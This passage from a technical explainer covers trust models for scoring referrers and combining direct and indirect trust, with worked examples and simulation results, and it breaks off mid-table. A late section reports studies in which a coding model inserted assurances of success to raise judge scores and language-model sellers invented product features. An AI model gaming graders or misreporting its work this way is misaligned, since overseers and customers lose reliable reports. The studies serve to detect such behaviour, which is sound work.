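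The conflict over this seller also helps the client judge the referrer's reports on other sellers. Suppose that referrers are either always honest or always random, and that the referrer in the running example also reports (8, 2) for a seller the client has never used. Before the conflict, the client would have estimated 0.63 for the new seller. Now that the probability that the referrer is honest is 0.16, the client should estimate 0.54. This doesn't count the client's five transactions twice, because they were with a different seller and had not already been used in this estimate.

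Buchegger and Le Boudec's trust rating does carry this kind of evidence from one provider to another. Zhang and Cohen (2008), in *Evaluating the trustworthiness of advice about seller agents in e-marketplaces*, object that it measures the similarity of two agents' opinions by their current ratings of a single provider, which they consider far too little evidence. They also point out that a client usually asks for advice about a seller because it has had few dealings with that seller, so its own experience with the seller is a poor standard for judging the adviser.

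Their alternative compares the client's and the referrer's ratings of all the sellers both have rated. It pairs each of the client's ratings with the referrer's closest earlier rating of the same seller, but only if both fall within the same short period, so that a change in the seller isn't mistaken for a lie. It counts matching pairs as good and differing pairs as bad, then uses a beta distribution to estimate trust in the referrer from the totals. If there are too few pairs, the client also considers how often the referrer agrees with the majority of other raters. This check has the same weakness as the outlier filter in markets where most raters are dishonest.

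## Scoring a referrer once its report can be checked

Buchegger and Le Boudec's test marks a whole report as true or false, and Zhang and Cohen's method does the same for each pair of ratings. Neither takes into account how far off the referrer was or how much evidence it claimed. Wang and colleagues give partial credit. After dealing with the provider directly, the client gives the report an *accuracy score* q between 0 and 1 and counts the report as q of a good referral and 1 − q of a bad one.

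The target of this update is the referrer, whose record with the client is (r_R, s_R). The referrer reports (r′, s′), the client transacts with the provider and gets (r, s), and the client compares the two records to work out q. It then multiplies the referrer's old counts by the retention factor λ, the share of old evidence it keeps, and adds the new evidence:

$$r_R\leftarrow \lambda r_R+c'q,\qquad s_R\leftarrow \lambda s_R+c'(1-q).$$

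Here c′ is the certainty of the report, so a referrer who claims little evidence gains or loses little. Wang and colleagues start a new referrer at (1, 1), which represents a client willing to listen to strangers. The client should use the updated record only for the referrer's reports on other providers, so that it doesn't count its own transactions twice.

### Five accuracy rules

Let α = r/(r + s) be the share of good transactions the client saw, and α′ = r′/(r′ + s′) the share the referrer reported. In the running example, α is 0.2 and α′ is 0.8.

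*Linear* takes the gap between the two shares:

$$q=1-|\alpha-\alpha'|.$$

Wang and colleagues use this scoring method as a baseline and object that it ignores how much evidence supports either figure. Suppose a referrer reports (0.1, 0.1) for a provider it hardly knows, and later reports (90, 10). If the true rate is 0.9, the first report gets a score of 0.6, although the referrer had claimed almost nothing. The general update already removes most of this problem, because c′ is close to zero for the first report.

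The *Jøsang* variant compares the means of the two beta distributions, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) and (r′ + 1)/(r′ + s′ + 2), and uses Jøsang's certainty for c′. Short records have means close to one half, so the gap between the means is smaller.

*Max-Certainty*, which Hang, Wang and Singh proposed in 2008, uses the client's own beta density. It divides the height of the curve at the reported rate by its height at the peak:

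$$q=\frac{\alpha'^{\,r}(1-\alpha')^{s}}{\alpha^{r}(1-\alpha)^{s}}.$$

The score is high if the reported rate is plausible given what the client has seen. The referrer's counts affect q only through α′, so a referrer can multiply them by a hundred without changing q.

*Sensitivity* reverses the roles. It takes the density implied by the report and asks how plausible the client's observed rate is under it:

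$$q=\frac{\alpha^{r'}(1-\alpha)^{s'}}{\alpha'^{\,r'}(1-\alpha')^{s'}}.$$

A referrer who claims a lot of evidence produces a narrow curve and scores very low if the client's observed rate falls outside it.

*Average*, the rule Wang and colleagues recommend, measures the typical distance between the client's observed rate and the rates that the report makes likely. It squares the distance from α to each possible rate x, averages over the report's beta distribution, and takes the square root. An average squared distance is always the squared distance to the mean plus the variance, so the client doesn't need to integrate anything:

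$$q=1-\sqrt{(\alpha-m')^{2}+v'}.$$

Here m′ and v′ are the mean and variance of the report's beta distribution, which are 0.75 and 0.0144 for the report of (8, 2).

The full version of this rule also multiplies the weight c′ by the certainty of the client's own record, since a client that is unsure of the provider is also unsure whether the referrer was right.

The table below shows how the report of (8, 2) scores against the client's (1, 4). The referrer starts at (1, 1), with a mean of 0.50, and the client does not discount old evidence.

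| Rule | Accuracy score q | Added to the referrer's counts | Trust in the referrer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.40 | (0.21, 0.31) | 0.49 |
| Jøsang | 0.54 | (0.45, 0.39) | 0.51 |
| Max-Certainty | 0.016 | (0.01, 0.51) | 0.44 |
| Sensitivity | 0.0002 | (0.00, 0.52) | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.44 | (0.09, 0.12) | 0.50 |

When a referrer tells a client to expect eight good transactions in ten and the client then gets one in five, the Jøsang variant slightly raises trust in the referrer, and Average lowers it by less than half a percentage point. But the exact calculation for a referrer who is either honest or reporting at random cut the probability of honesty from 0.50 to 0.16. Even if the referrer kept making the same mistake about other providers, its trust would settle at 0.44 under Average, compared with near zero under Sensitivity.

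### How the scores change with more evidence

Wang and colleagues compare the rules by four properties. A rule is *bounded* if q always stays between 0 and 1, and *monotonic* if, for a given report, q falls as the client's observed rate moves further from the reported one. They prove that every rule has both. (Under Average the best score comes when the client's rate equals the mean of the report's distribution, so a report of (8, 2) does best at 0.75 instead of 0.80.)

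A rule is *asymptotically sensitive* if q goes to zero as the evidence grows, however small the fixed difference between the two rates. Wang and colleagues treat this as a defect and prove that Max-Certainty and Sensitivity both have it. Both scores equal e^(−nD), where D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates and n is the client's number of transactions for Max-Certainty and the referrer's for Sensitivity. If the rates differ at all, D is positive and the score shrinks exponentially with n. In the running example D is 0.83, and the scores differ so much because the client has five transactions and the referrer claims ten.

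The fourth property is being *convergent*, which means that q approaches 1 − |α − α′| as the referrer claims more evidence. Linear has this property by definition, and Average has it because the variance in its formula approaches zero.

Their numerical comparison uses a provider whose observed rate is 0.50 and a referrer who reports 0.55:

| Client's counts | Report | Max-Certainty | Sensitivity | Linear | Average |
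|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 0.9) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| (1, 1) | (220, 180) | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| (200, 200) | (1.1, 0.9) | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| (200, 200) | (220, 180) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

(They print 0.95 for Average in the second and fourth rows, but the formula gives 0.94.)

The scores of 0.13 are too harsh, because two honest observers with 400 transactions each would differ by 0.05 or more about one time in six. Max-Certainty is even less fair to a referrer with a short record. Wang and colleagues give the example of a provider with a record of (800, 200) and a referrer who reports (19, 6), a rate of 0.76 instead of 0.80. An honest referrer with 25 transactions would be off by at least that much 80% of the time, yet the Max-Certainty formula gives this one a score of about 0.01, compared with 0.90 under Average.

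But sensitivity to large amounts of evidence is not always a defect. Suppose both parties have 40,000 transactions and their rates are still 0.50 and 0.55. Chance cannot explain the difference, so either the referrer is misreporting or the provider treats them differently. Linear and Average still give 0.95, which is reasonable for judging whether the report was close enough to be useful, but wrong for judging whether the referrer told the truth. Even a small deliberate distortion matters, because the referrer may be preparing a larger one.

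Another drawback of convergence is that q has no fixed zero point to mark a referrer who knows nothing. Suppose providers' true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and everyone claims long records. A referrer who invents a rate at random is off by one third on average, so Linear and Average give it a long-run trust of about 0.67. One who reports 50% for every provider gets 0.75. One who always swaps good and bad gets 0.50, the same as a stranger. A client that uses these values as discounting weights will give substantial weight to reports that contain no information.

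### The simulations

Wang and colleagues simulated one client, one provider and one referrer over 100 steps. At each step the client received a report and made 50 transactions with the provider, then updated its trust in the referrer. The referrer's behaviour followed one of six patterns: good 90% of the time, alternating every two steps, good for the first half and bad for the second, completely random, a random walk, or a random walk with momentum. They compared Linear, Jøsang, Max-Certainty and Average at every level of forgetting from none to total.

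Average did not have the lowest error for every pattern, but Wang and colleagues call its results competitive and say that most of the other rules failed on at least one pattern. They report no significant differences in average prediction error, which they attribute to the certainty weight c′ that all the rules share.

A second simulation used two referrers, one of which turned bad at step 50. The provider's true rate was 0.90 throughout. At that point, the client's estimate based on the two referrals fell from 0.90 to about 0.71, then recovered to 0.88 in about five steps and rose slowly toward 0.90. Trust in the corrupted referrer, which had risen to 0.98, dropped to 0.15 in about ten steps, while trust in the good one rose to nearly 1.

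This is a quick recovery, but from an obvious lie. If trust here is the share of the referrer's record that is good, Average can only push it down to 0.15 if the reports put the provider's rate close to zero, almost the opposite of the truth. The speed also depends on forgetting. If the client had weighted all reports equally, ten terrible reports after fifty excellent ones would have left trust above 0.8. And a client that makes 50 transactions with a provider between reports has little need for referrals. A client with only five transactions checks reports against a much noisier standard.

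### Does Average punish exaggeration?

Wang and colleagues wanted a rule that catches referrers who inflate their counts. They argue against Max-Certainty with an example in which a provider's record is (2, 1) and a referrer reports (1000, 1000). They say this report should count against the referrer because it claims far too much evidence and could override many honest reports, yet Max-Certainty scores it the same as a report of (5, 5).

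Average does worse on the same example. It gives (5, 5) a score of 0.78 and (1000, 1000) a score of 0.83. It also scores an inflated report higher when the reported rate is right. If the client's record is (4, 1), an honest report of (4, 1) scores 0.82 and an inflated report of (40, 10) scores 0.94. The inflated report also has a higher certainty, 0.73 instead of 0.41, so under the full rule a referrer that exaggerates earns trust twice as fast, adding about 0.28 to its good count instead of 0.14.

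When the reported and observed rates match, claiming more transactions always raises q, because it shrinks the variance and moves the mean toward the right rate. Exaggeration also scores higher on average when the referrer's record varies by chance. Suppose the true rate is 0.8, the client knows it well, and the referrer has had five transactions. Averaged over the records the referrer might have, an honest report scores 0.80, and the same report with its counts multiplied by ten scores 0.85.

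Exaggerating the amount of evidence lowers a referrer's score only when the reported rate is wrong in certain ways, mainly when it is too extreme. In the running example, claiming (80, 20) instead of (8, 2) reduces q from 0.44 to 0.40 and gives the penalty more weight.

This is hard to reconcile with one of the paper's simulations, in which a "Rumor" referrer reported accurately for 50 steps and then began to exaggerate its evidence. Wang and colleagues give the example of reporting (40, 10) instead of (4, 1). They report that Average responded to the exaggeration by lowering trust in the referrer, while the other rules did not react. But the published formula would raise trust in the referrer if the exaggerated reports kept the right success rate. Perhaps the simulated exaggerations also distorted the rate, or the simulation used a different version of the rule. Until someone settles this,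 a client should not rely on Average to catch inflated counts.

An "Honest" referrer in the same set of simulations gave neutral reports with little certainty until step 50, when it had gathered enough experience to report well. Average kept trust in this referrer roughly neutral in the first half and raised it in the second, while Max-Certainty lowered trust in it because of the early reports. This result does fit the formulas, because a neutral report matches the client's 50 transactions poorly and so gets a low q under Max-Certainty. The client also kept only 80% of the old counts at each step, so even lightly weighted penalties soon made up most of the referrer's record.

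### What a proper scoring rule would require

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster can expect its best score by reporting what it really believes. The standard example is squared error. If a referrer believes that the next transaction will go well with probability x and reports p, its expected loss is

$$x(1-p)^2+(1-x)p^2=(p-x)^2+x(1-x),$$

which is smallest at p = x. Linear is not proper when the client checks a report against a single transaction. The expected loss is then x(1 − p) + (1 − x)p, which is a straight line in p, so a referrer who believes 0.6 should report 1. Average has a different fault. For any given mean, its score rises as the variance falls, whatever the client observes. A referrer that wants a high score should therefore always claim as many transactions as it can.

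Rewarding honest counts is harder than rewarding honest rates. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) study learners that predict a distribution over probabilities, such as a beta distribution. They conclude that no loss function seems to reward such a learner for reporting its uncertainty faithfully in the way that proper scoring rules reward honest ordinary forecasts. For example, reports of (1, 1) and (1000, 1000) both predict a good outcome with probability 0.5, so the outcome of a single transaction cannot distinguish them.

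A client has a way round this if it makes several transactions with the same provider. The two reports then predict different things. The first allows for a run of five good outcomes much more readily than the second, because it leaves open that the provider is excellent. The client can score the whole batch by the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to it:

$$\ln\frac{B(r+r'+1,\;s+s'+1)}{B(r'+1,\;s'+1)},$$

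where B(a, b) is the integral of x^(a−1)(1 − x)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. This is the *logarithmic score*, which is proper, and with two or more transactions it depends on the claimed counts as well as the rate.

Take a referrer whose real record is (4, 1) and who considers reporting (40, 10), with the client about to make five transactions:

| Good outcomes in the client's five | Probability under (4, 1) | Probability under (40, 10) |
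|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

If four or five transactions go well, the exaggerator still gets the better score. If two or fewer do, it loses heavily, and based on its real record that will happen about 20% of the time. The honest report scores 0.11 higher on average. The client therefore needs many reports before a proper rule exposes exaggeration.

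The exact Bayesian calculation for a doubtful referrer already uses this score. In the running example, the client's record of (1, 4) was about 0.19 times as likely under the report as under the uniform prior, so the score is the logarithm of that ratio, −1.7. If the client's record had been (4, 1), the score would have been +0.7. A referrer who knows nothing and reports (0, 0) scores zero, and a misleading report scores below zero. If liars pick their reports at random, the sum of a referrer's scores across providers is the change in the log odds that it is honest. The sum can fall outside the range 0 to 1, so a client can't use it directly as q in the general update, but the client can convert the resulting odds into a probability.

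Even a proper scoring rule motivates honest reports only from a referrer that cares about its score. A seller's accomplice, for example, may accept a lower score in return for one large sale.

### TRAVOS: what happened after similar reports

TRAVOS scores a referrer using what happened on earlier occasions when that referrer said something similar. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) published the model in a journal article, and Teacy (2006) works through an example in *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources*.

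The client divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, such as five of width 0.2, and assigns each report to a bin by its mean. Whenever it transacts with a provider after hearing a report, it records the outcome in that report's bin. When a new report arrives, the client counts the good outcomes C and bad outcomes F in the same bin and forms the distribution Beta(C+1, F+1). The accuracy estimate ρ is the share of this distribution that lies inside the bin. If reports of around 0.7 have preceded good outcomes about 70% of the time, ρ is high.

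The client then pulls the report toward the uniform distribution, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. If the report's distribution has mean m and standard deviation σ, the adjusted values are

$$\bar m=0.5+\rho\,(m-0.5),\qquad \bar\sigma=0.289+\rho\,(\sigma-0.289).$$

The client converts these into a beta distribution, subtracts the uniform prior to get counts, and adds them to its own.

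In Teacy's example, a client asks three referrers about a provider of web content, and the first is secretly a competitor of that provider. They report good and bad outcomes of (15, 46), (4, 1) and (3, 0). Simple addition gives (22, 47) and a mean of 0.32, so the client would choose a rival provider whom it trusts at 0.61. But the first referrer's mean of 0.25 falls in the bin from 0.2 to 0.4, and after its earlier reports in that bin the client saw 11 good outcomes and 4 bad. That gives ρ = 0.0049, which reduces the report's weight from 61 transactions to about a fortieth of a transaction. The other two referrers have ρ of 0.78 and 0.74. The adjusted reports together give a mean of 0.74, so the client chooses the original provider over the rival.

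With no history in a bin, ρ is the bin's width, 0.2. In the running example, this reduces the report of (8, 2) to about (0.54, 0.26). Adding the client's own (1, 4) gives an estimate of 0.33, the same as the exact calculation for a referrer who is honest half the time. The match is partly luck, because a different number of bins would change the estimate. If the client then records its one good and four bad transactions in the referrer's bin, ρ drops from 0.20 to 0.04, a much stronger reaction than any of the five accuracy rules produced.

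TRAVOS also limits exaggeration better than Average, because it adjusts the standard deviation instead of the counts. When ρ is 0.5, a claim of (700, 300) adds about 7 transactions to the client's total. When ρ is 0.9, it adds about 120, and the protection disappears as ρ approaches 1.

Wang and colleagues object that someone has to choose the number of bins and that TRAVOS assumes behaviour never changes. A further weakness is that ρ pools outcomes from every provider in the bin. In a market where sellers average 0.7, a referrer who reports 0.7 for every one of them will get a ρ near 1, although its reports can't help the client choose between sellers. If it also claims a thousand transactions each time, the client will become very sure that all sellers are equally reliable.

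### ITEA: weighting referrers by their past losses

Parhizkar, Nikravan and Zilles (2019), in *Indirect Trust is Simple to Establish*, argue that most of this complexity is unnecessary. Their method, ITEA (Indirect Trust with Expert Advice), uses an algorithm from online learning, in which a learner revises its forecasts after each outcome.

Each of K referrers gives a single number f between 0 and 1 for each provider. The client's estimate for a provider is a weighted average of these numbers, with all weights equal at first. The client deals with the provider that has the highest estimate and sees an outcome o, which is 1 if the transaction went well and 0 if it did not. It then multiplies each referrer's weight for that provider by

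$$e^{-\eta(f-o)^2},$$

where η is a learning rate that sets how fast weights fall. The client need not store old reports, because the weights already contain the record of past losses.

The loss is the squared error, which is proper for the reported rate. ITEA doesn't use transaction counts, so a referrer that claims a million transactions gains only a slightly more extreme mean. But ITEA also treats an honest referrer with two transactions the same as one with two thousand.

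In the running example, the referrer reported 0.75, and its total loss over the client's five transactions is 2.31. A second referrer who had reported 0.29 would have had a total loss of 0.84. The learning rate for 100 referrers and 50 transactions is 0.86, which reduces the first referrer's weight to 28% of the second's. Because only relative weights matter, a client with just the first referrer would keep its estimate at 0.75 however badly the transactions went.

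However the referrers behave, the algorithm guarantees that the client's total loss over T transactions with a provider exceeds that of the best of K referrers by at most √(T ln K / 2). For 100 referrers and 50 transactions, the bound is 10.7. A client that always predicted 0.5 would lose 12.5, so the guarantee is of little use over so few transactions. It becomes useful over thousands of transactions, because the bound grows more slowly than T.

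The evidence for ITEA therefore comes mainly from simulation. Parhizkar and colleagues simulated one client, ten providers with random success rates from 0.1 to 0.9, and 100 referrers who had each dealt with every provider about 300 times. They compared ITEA with TRAVOS and HABIT, and also with MET, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose a network of referrers, and ACT, which uses reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of the client's transactions that failed before 50 had succeeded, when 90% of referrers were unreliable. Always choosing the best provider would give about 14%, and choosing at random about 50%.

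| What unreliable referrers did | ITEA | TRAVOS | MET | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rates for about half the providers | 15% | 16% | 15% | 17% |
| Invented rates for every provider | 17% | 17% | 29% | 25% |
| Gave every provider a perfect record | 16% | 15% | 13% | 43% |
| Praised only the bad providers | 23% | 21% | 59% | 60% |
| Condemned only the good providers | 62% | 59% | 60% | 53% |

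ITEA roughly matched TRAVOS and took 0.23 seconds for 50 transactions, compared with 11 for TRAVOS and 54 for MET. HABIT did worse than every other method except in the last row's setting, where it did best by a wide margin. Parhizkar and colleagues suggest that HABIT's strength is handling direct experience.

The last row shows a limit on any method that scores referrers by results. When liars condemn only the good providers, the client deals with mediocre ones, which the same referrers describe truthfully. Every report it checks is therefore true, and it never tries the providers they lied about. The client does worse than if it had chosen at random. It can guard against this only by occasionally trying a provider that its referrers advise against.

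ITEA also chose good providers when its estimates were inaccurate. When 90% of referrers gave every provider a perfect record, its estimates were off by 0.44 on average after 50 transactions, compared with 0.11 for TRAVOS. Its choices were still good because uniform praise raises every estimate, so the honest minority's reports determine the ranking. The estimates stayed poor partly because ITEA keeps separate weights for each provider, so what the client learns about a referrer from one provider doesn't carry over to the next. Separate weights are useful when referrers lie selectively, but they waste evidence about referrers who lie consistently.

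A discredited referrer can return under a new name, which is called *whitewashing*. In Parhizkar and colleagues' figures, whitewashing raised ITEA's share of bad transactions from 23% to 55% when liars praised only the bad providers, because newcomers receive the average weight. Parhizkar and colleagues nevertheless describe all the methods as robust to whitewashing.

Parhizkar and colleagues also showed that the result of a comparison can depend on which providers are simulated, a criticism that applies to much of this literature. An earlier study that used one fixed set of providers had found that MET beat TRAVOS. Averaged over 100 random sets, the two did equally well, and for each pair of systems they could find a set that favoured either one. Wang and colleagues' test of a corrupted referrer has the same weakness because it used a single provider with a rate of 0.90. In the ITEA simulations,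 no provider or referrer changed its behaviour over time. Every honest referrer also had a long record, so the simulations don't test how a method should treat a truthful report based on a few transactions.

### Reports by language-model agents

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents that report on their own work. Such an agent is both provider and referrer, so a single score can't distinguish a poor worker who is candid from a good one who exaggerates. The paper recommends scoring the report separately from the task. It proposes a test that pairs the same work with three reports, one overstated, one faithful and one too cautious. Only the reporting score should differ between them. The equivalent test for referrals is the comparison between (4, 1) and (40, 10), two reports that Average ranks in the wrong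 order.

Checking a report is only as reliable as the record used to check it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) checks an agent's claim of success by regrading the result instead of using the score on file, because the original grader may have been wrong. If the system can't rerun the grader, it marks the claim unconfirmed and draws no conclusion. Wang and colleagues similarly give an update less weight if the client's own record is short. A false claim doesn't prove intent to deceive, and *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* uses "lie" only for a claim that the evidence contradicts.

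Where agents work as a team, *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) gives each one a credibility score and multiplies it by a factor after every task, much as ITEA does. But ITEA compares each referrer's own forecast with the outcome, whereas this system rewards the team's answer and divides the reward in proportion to each agent's contribution. An agent whose correct answer the team ignored may therefore gain little. In the experiments, another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answers. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* warns that confident wording can sway such judges, and describes a model that learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores without making it more accurate.

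Sometimes nobody can check the claim. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace in which language models wrote product listings and the platform saw only customer complaints. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%, even when instructed to be honest. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so penalising every complaint would also hurt honest sellers. Yang and colleagues therefore forgive complaints up to a threshold just above this background rate, about 7.5% in their setting. Above the threshold, they penalise sellers with high reputations more, because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same number of false claims produces fewer complaints. For the same excess of complaints, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with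 no reputation.

The penalty reduced dishonest sellers' sales without harming honest sellers. The models became more honest only when they received a short prompt, after their reputation had fallen, to reconsider what might have caused the loss. Background noise causes a similar problem for a client that scores referrers on a handful of transactions, since an honest referrer with five transactions has a mean score of only 0.80 under Average. But the client can't copy the threshold directly, because it relies on honest sellers being common enough to reveal the normal rate of complaints.

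## Shifting weight from referrals to direct experience

After scoring its referrers, a client can combine their reports into one indirect trust value for each provider. It also has a direct trust value for any provider it has dealt with. Many models compute the two separately and average them:

$$T=w\,T_{\text{indirect}}+(1-w)\,T_{\text{direct}},$$

where w is the weight on referrals. In the running example, indirect trust is 0.75 and direct trust is 0.29, and w determines where the estimate falls between them.

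Yu, Shen and colleagues (2014) reviewed earlier models in *Filtering trust opinions through reinforcement learning*. They found that most models with a fixed weight on referrals, w, set it to 0.5, while some used only one source. They also cite an experiment without biased reports, in which referrals gave an accurate picture sooner but direct experience was more useful in the long run. This suggests that w should start high and fall.

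### Weights that depend on the number of transactions

A fixed average gives 0.52 in the running example, but the referrals would keep half the weight even after the client had made a thousand transactions itself. The client could instead treat its direct trust as one more referrer. With ten other referrers, its own experience starts with a weight of 1/11, or 9%. That share can grow if the client's own record predicts outcomes better than the reports do.

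Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Direct Trust and Indirect Trust in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a referral weight that falls exponentially with n, the number of transactions the client has had with the provider:

$$w=e^{-0.1n}.$$

After five transactions, the weight on referrals is 0.61, and the combined trust is 0.61 × 0.75 + 0.39 × 0.29, or about 0.57. The weight drops to 0.37 after ten transactions and 0.05 after thirty. Parhizkar and colleagues adapted the function from a model that used it to reduce the weight of old ratings, and did not tune the constant 0.1.

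A client that adds counts doesn't need a separate weighting rule, because a report of n′ transactions makes up n′/(n + n′) of the pooled evidence, and this share falls as n grows. The table compares the two approaches and a linear rule described below.

| Client's own transactions | Exponential rule | Adding a report of 10 | Adding a report of 100 | Linear rule, margin 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
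| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0 |

The exponential rule at first gives the referrals the weight of ten transactions, then reduces that weight as the client gains experience. By the time the client has thirty transactions of its own, the referrals count for about 1.6. If the referrals are accurate, this wastes evidence, because a report doesn't become less informative when the client learns something for itself. But it protects the client from a referrer who claims thousands of transactions, since the weight doesn't depend on the number claimed.

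The exponential rule ignores the size of the claim, which also causes a problem when a report contains little evidence. If the referrer reports (0, 0), indirect trust is 0.5, the value for a stranger, and the rule still gives it a weight of 0.61. A report with no transactions therefore raises the client's estimate from 0.29 to 0.42. Adding counts would correctly leave the estimate at 0.29.

The linear rule, which Yu and colleagues describe from earlier work, lowers the referral weight in a straight line until the client has enough transactions to do without referrals. For a margin of error ε and a confidence level θ, a standard bound from probability theory gives the number needed:

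$$N_{\min}=-\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1-\theta}{2}.$$

At 95% confidence, this is about 46 transactions for a margin of 0.2 and 184 for a margin of 0.1. In the running example, the 0.2 margin gives a combined trust of 0.70, the highest of any rule here.

### TRAVOS's stopping rule

In TRAVOS, a client asks for referrals only when its confidence in its own estimate of a provider's rate is below a threshold. Otherwise, it uses only its own record. Confidence is the probability that the provider's true rate lies within a chosen margin of the estimate.

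In Teacy's worked example, the error margin is 0.2 and the confidence threshold is 0.95. A provider with 17 successes and 5 failures has a confidence of 0.98, so the client doesn't ask anyone about it. A provider with 3 successes and no failures has a higher trust estimate, 0.80, but a confidence of only 0.87, so the client consults referrers before choosing it.

With the same settings, the client in the running example has a confidence of 0.79 and would ask for referrals. If one in five of its transactions continued to go well, its confidence would be 0.92 at (2, 8) and 0.96 at (3, 12), and it would stop asking between those two points. The linear rule needs three times as many transactions for the same margin because its bound has to hold for any success rate, whereas TRAVOS uses the client's actual record.

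Below the threshold, Teacy's client adds the discounted counts to its own, so the estimate can jump when the client stops using referrals. If the client's own counts are (3, 12), dropping a fully trusted report of (8, 2) would change the estimate from 0.44 to 0.24. The jump is much smaller if TRAVOS has already discounted the report. For a referrer with no history, the estimate would change from 0.26 to 0.24.

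The rule spares a confident client the effort of asking other customers, which was part of Teacy's reason for it. However, the client then stops hearing from them, so it may be slow to learn that a provider has got worse.

### Learning the weight from outcomes

ACT, the model that Yu and colleagues introduced, learns the weight for each provider. Each source of trust implies a recommendation, which is to deal with the provider if the trust value is at least 0.5. After the transaction, a source whose recommendation matched the outcome earns 1 point, and one whose recommendation did not match loses 10. The client keeps a score p for each source and updates it by

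$$p\leftarrow p+\rho\,(\text{points}-\text{running average})\,(1-\text{weight}),$$

where ρ is the learning rate, 0.4 in the published experiments. The weight of direct trust is then

$$\frac{e^{p_{\text{direct}}}}{e^{p_{\text{direct}}}+e^{p_{\text{indirect}}}}.$$

In the running example, the agent would avoid the provider based on direct trust but deal with it based on indirect trust. Suppose both sources start with equal weights and running averages of zero, and the next transaction goes badly. The score becomes 0.2 for direct trust and −2 for indirect trust, and the weight of direct trust rises from 0.50 to 0.90. If the transaction had gone well, that weight would have dropped to 0.10. With these settings, a single outcome has a very strong effect on the weights.

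ACT also ignores differences that don't change a recommendation. Direct trust of 0.55 and indirect trust of 0.95 are very different forecasts, but both lead to a recommendation to deal, so both earn the same points.

Parhizkar and colleagues tried a smoother alternative, treating direct and indirect trust as two forecasters and weighting them with the algorithm from ITEA, which lowers each referrer's weight according to its squared error. Suppose the client's one good transaction came first. Over the five transactions, direct trust has a total squared error of 1.22, and the report has 2.31. With a learning rate of about 0.1, which suits 500 transactions, the referral weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.47, and the combined trust is 0.50.

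Yu and colleagues tested ACT's weighting in a market with 1,000 providers, a tenth of which were honest. Each client had 200 tasks, and up to 80% of the referrers lied. Clients using ACT missed a 32% smaller share of possible gains than clients relying only on direct experience, a 23% smaller share than those using only referrals, and a 17% smaller share than those using either a fixed average or the linear rule. Direct experience did worst partly because a client with 200 tasks can't try 1,000 providers.

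### The 2020 comparison

Parhizkar and colleagues compared the weighting rules systematically in a much smaller market. One client dealt with ten providers, whose success rates were set at random between 0.1 and 0.9 and stayed fixed during each run. Ten referrers had already made a total of 1,000 transactions with these providers, about ten for each referrer and provider. The client always chose the provider with the highest combined trust, and the run ended after 500 successes. The score was the share of the client's transactions that failed, averaged over 100 runs. A client that always chose the best provider would score about 0.14.

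They combined the weighting rules with four ways of computing indirect trust: ITEA, TRAVOS, ACT and MET. Dishonest referrers made up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the total and behaved in one of 14 ways:

- In two settings they invented success rates, either for about half the providers or for all of them.
- In six settings they ran providers down or talked them up. They did this by giving about half of them the worst or best record they had seen, by shifting every rate by at least 0.8, or by claiming a million bad or a million good transactions with everyone.
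- In two settings they lied selectively, condemning only the good providers or praising only the bad ones.
- In four settings they switched between telling the truth and swapping good and bad counts. *Camouflaged* referrers were honest for 100 interactions and then lied. Others lied for only the second hundred, alternated every ten, or chose at random each time.

Direct trust alone scored 0.232, which was usually worse than combining it with referrals. TRAVOS scored better than direct trust alone except when 80% of referrers condemned only the good providers. The table shows some of the results with 80% dishonest referrers.

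| What dishonest referrers did | ITEA, referrals only | ITEA, exponential rule | TRAVOS, referrals only | TRAVOS, exponential rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rates for about half the providers | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| Invented rates for every provider | 0.202 | 0.182 | 0.194 | 0.190 |
| Praised only the bad providers | 0.149 | 0.155 | 0.148 | 0.152 |
| Were honest for 100 interactions, then lied | 0.494 | 0.144 | 0.202 | 0.146 |
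| Alternated every ten interactions | 0.360 | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Condemned only the good providers | 0.551 | 0.506 | 0.338 | 0.322 |

When referrers behaved consistently, ITEA and TRAVOS often gained nothing from direct trust. Parhizkar and colleagues suggest that by the time direct trust becomes reliable, these methods have already learned which referrers are reliable. Many of the scores were also already close to 0.14, which left little room for improvement.

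Direct trust helped most when referrers changed their behaviour. With 80% camouflaged liars, it cut ITEA's failure rate from 0.494 to 0.144. By the time the liars started lying, the client had usually made many transactions with a good provider. After 100 transactions with a provider, the exponential rule gives referrals about it a weight of less than 0.0001, so lies about it have almost no effect. The failure rate was 0.144 whether 40%, 60% or 80% of the referrers were liars, which fits this explanation.

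In Parhizkar and colleagues' earlier tests of ITEA, camouflage made almost no difference. Those runs ended after 50 or 100 successes, perhaps too soon for the attack to have much effect.

Across all 14 settings, four shares of liars and four referral methods, there were 224 comparisons between using referrals alone and adding direct trust by a given rule:

| Weighting rule | Significantly fewer failures | Significantly more failures |
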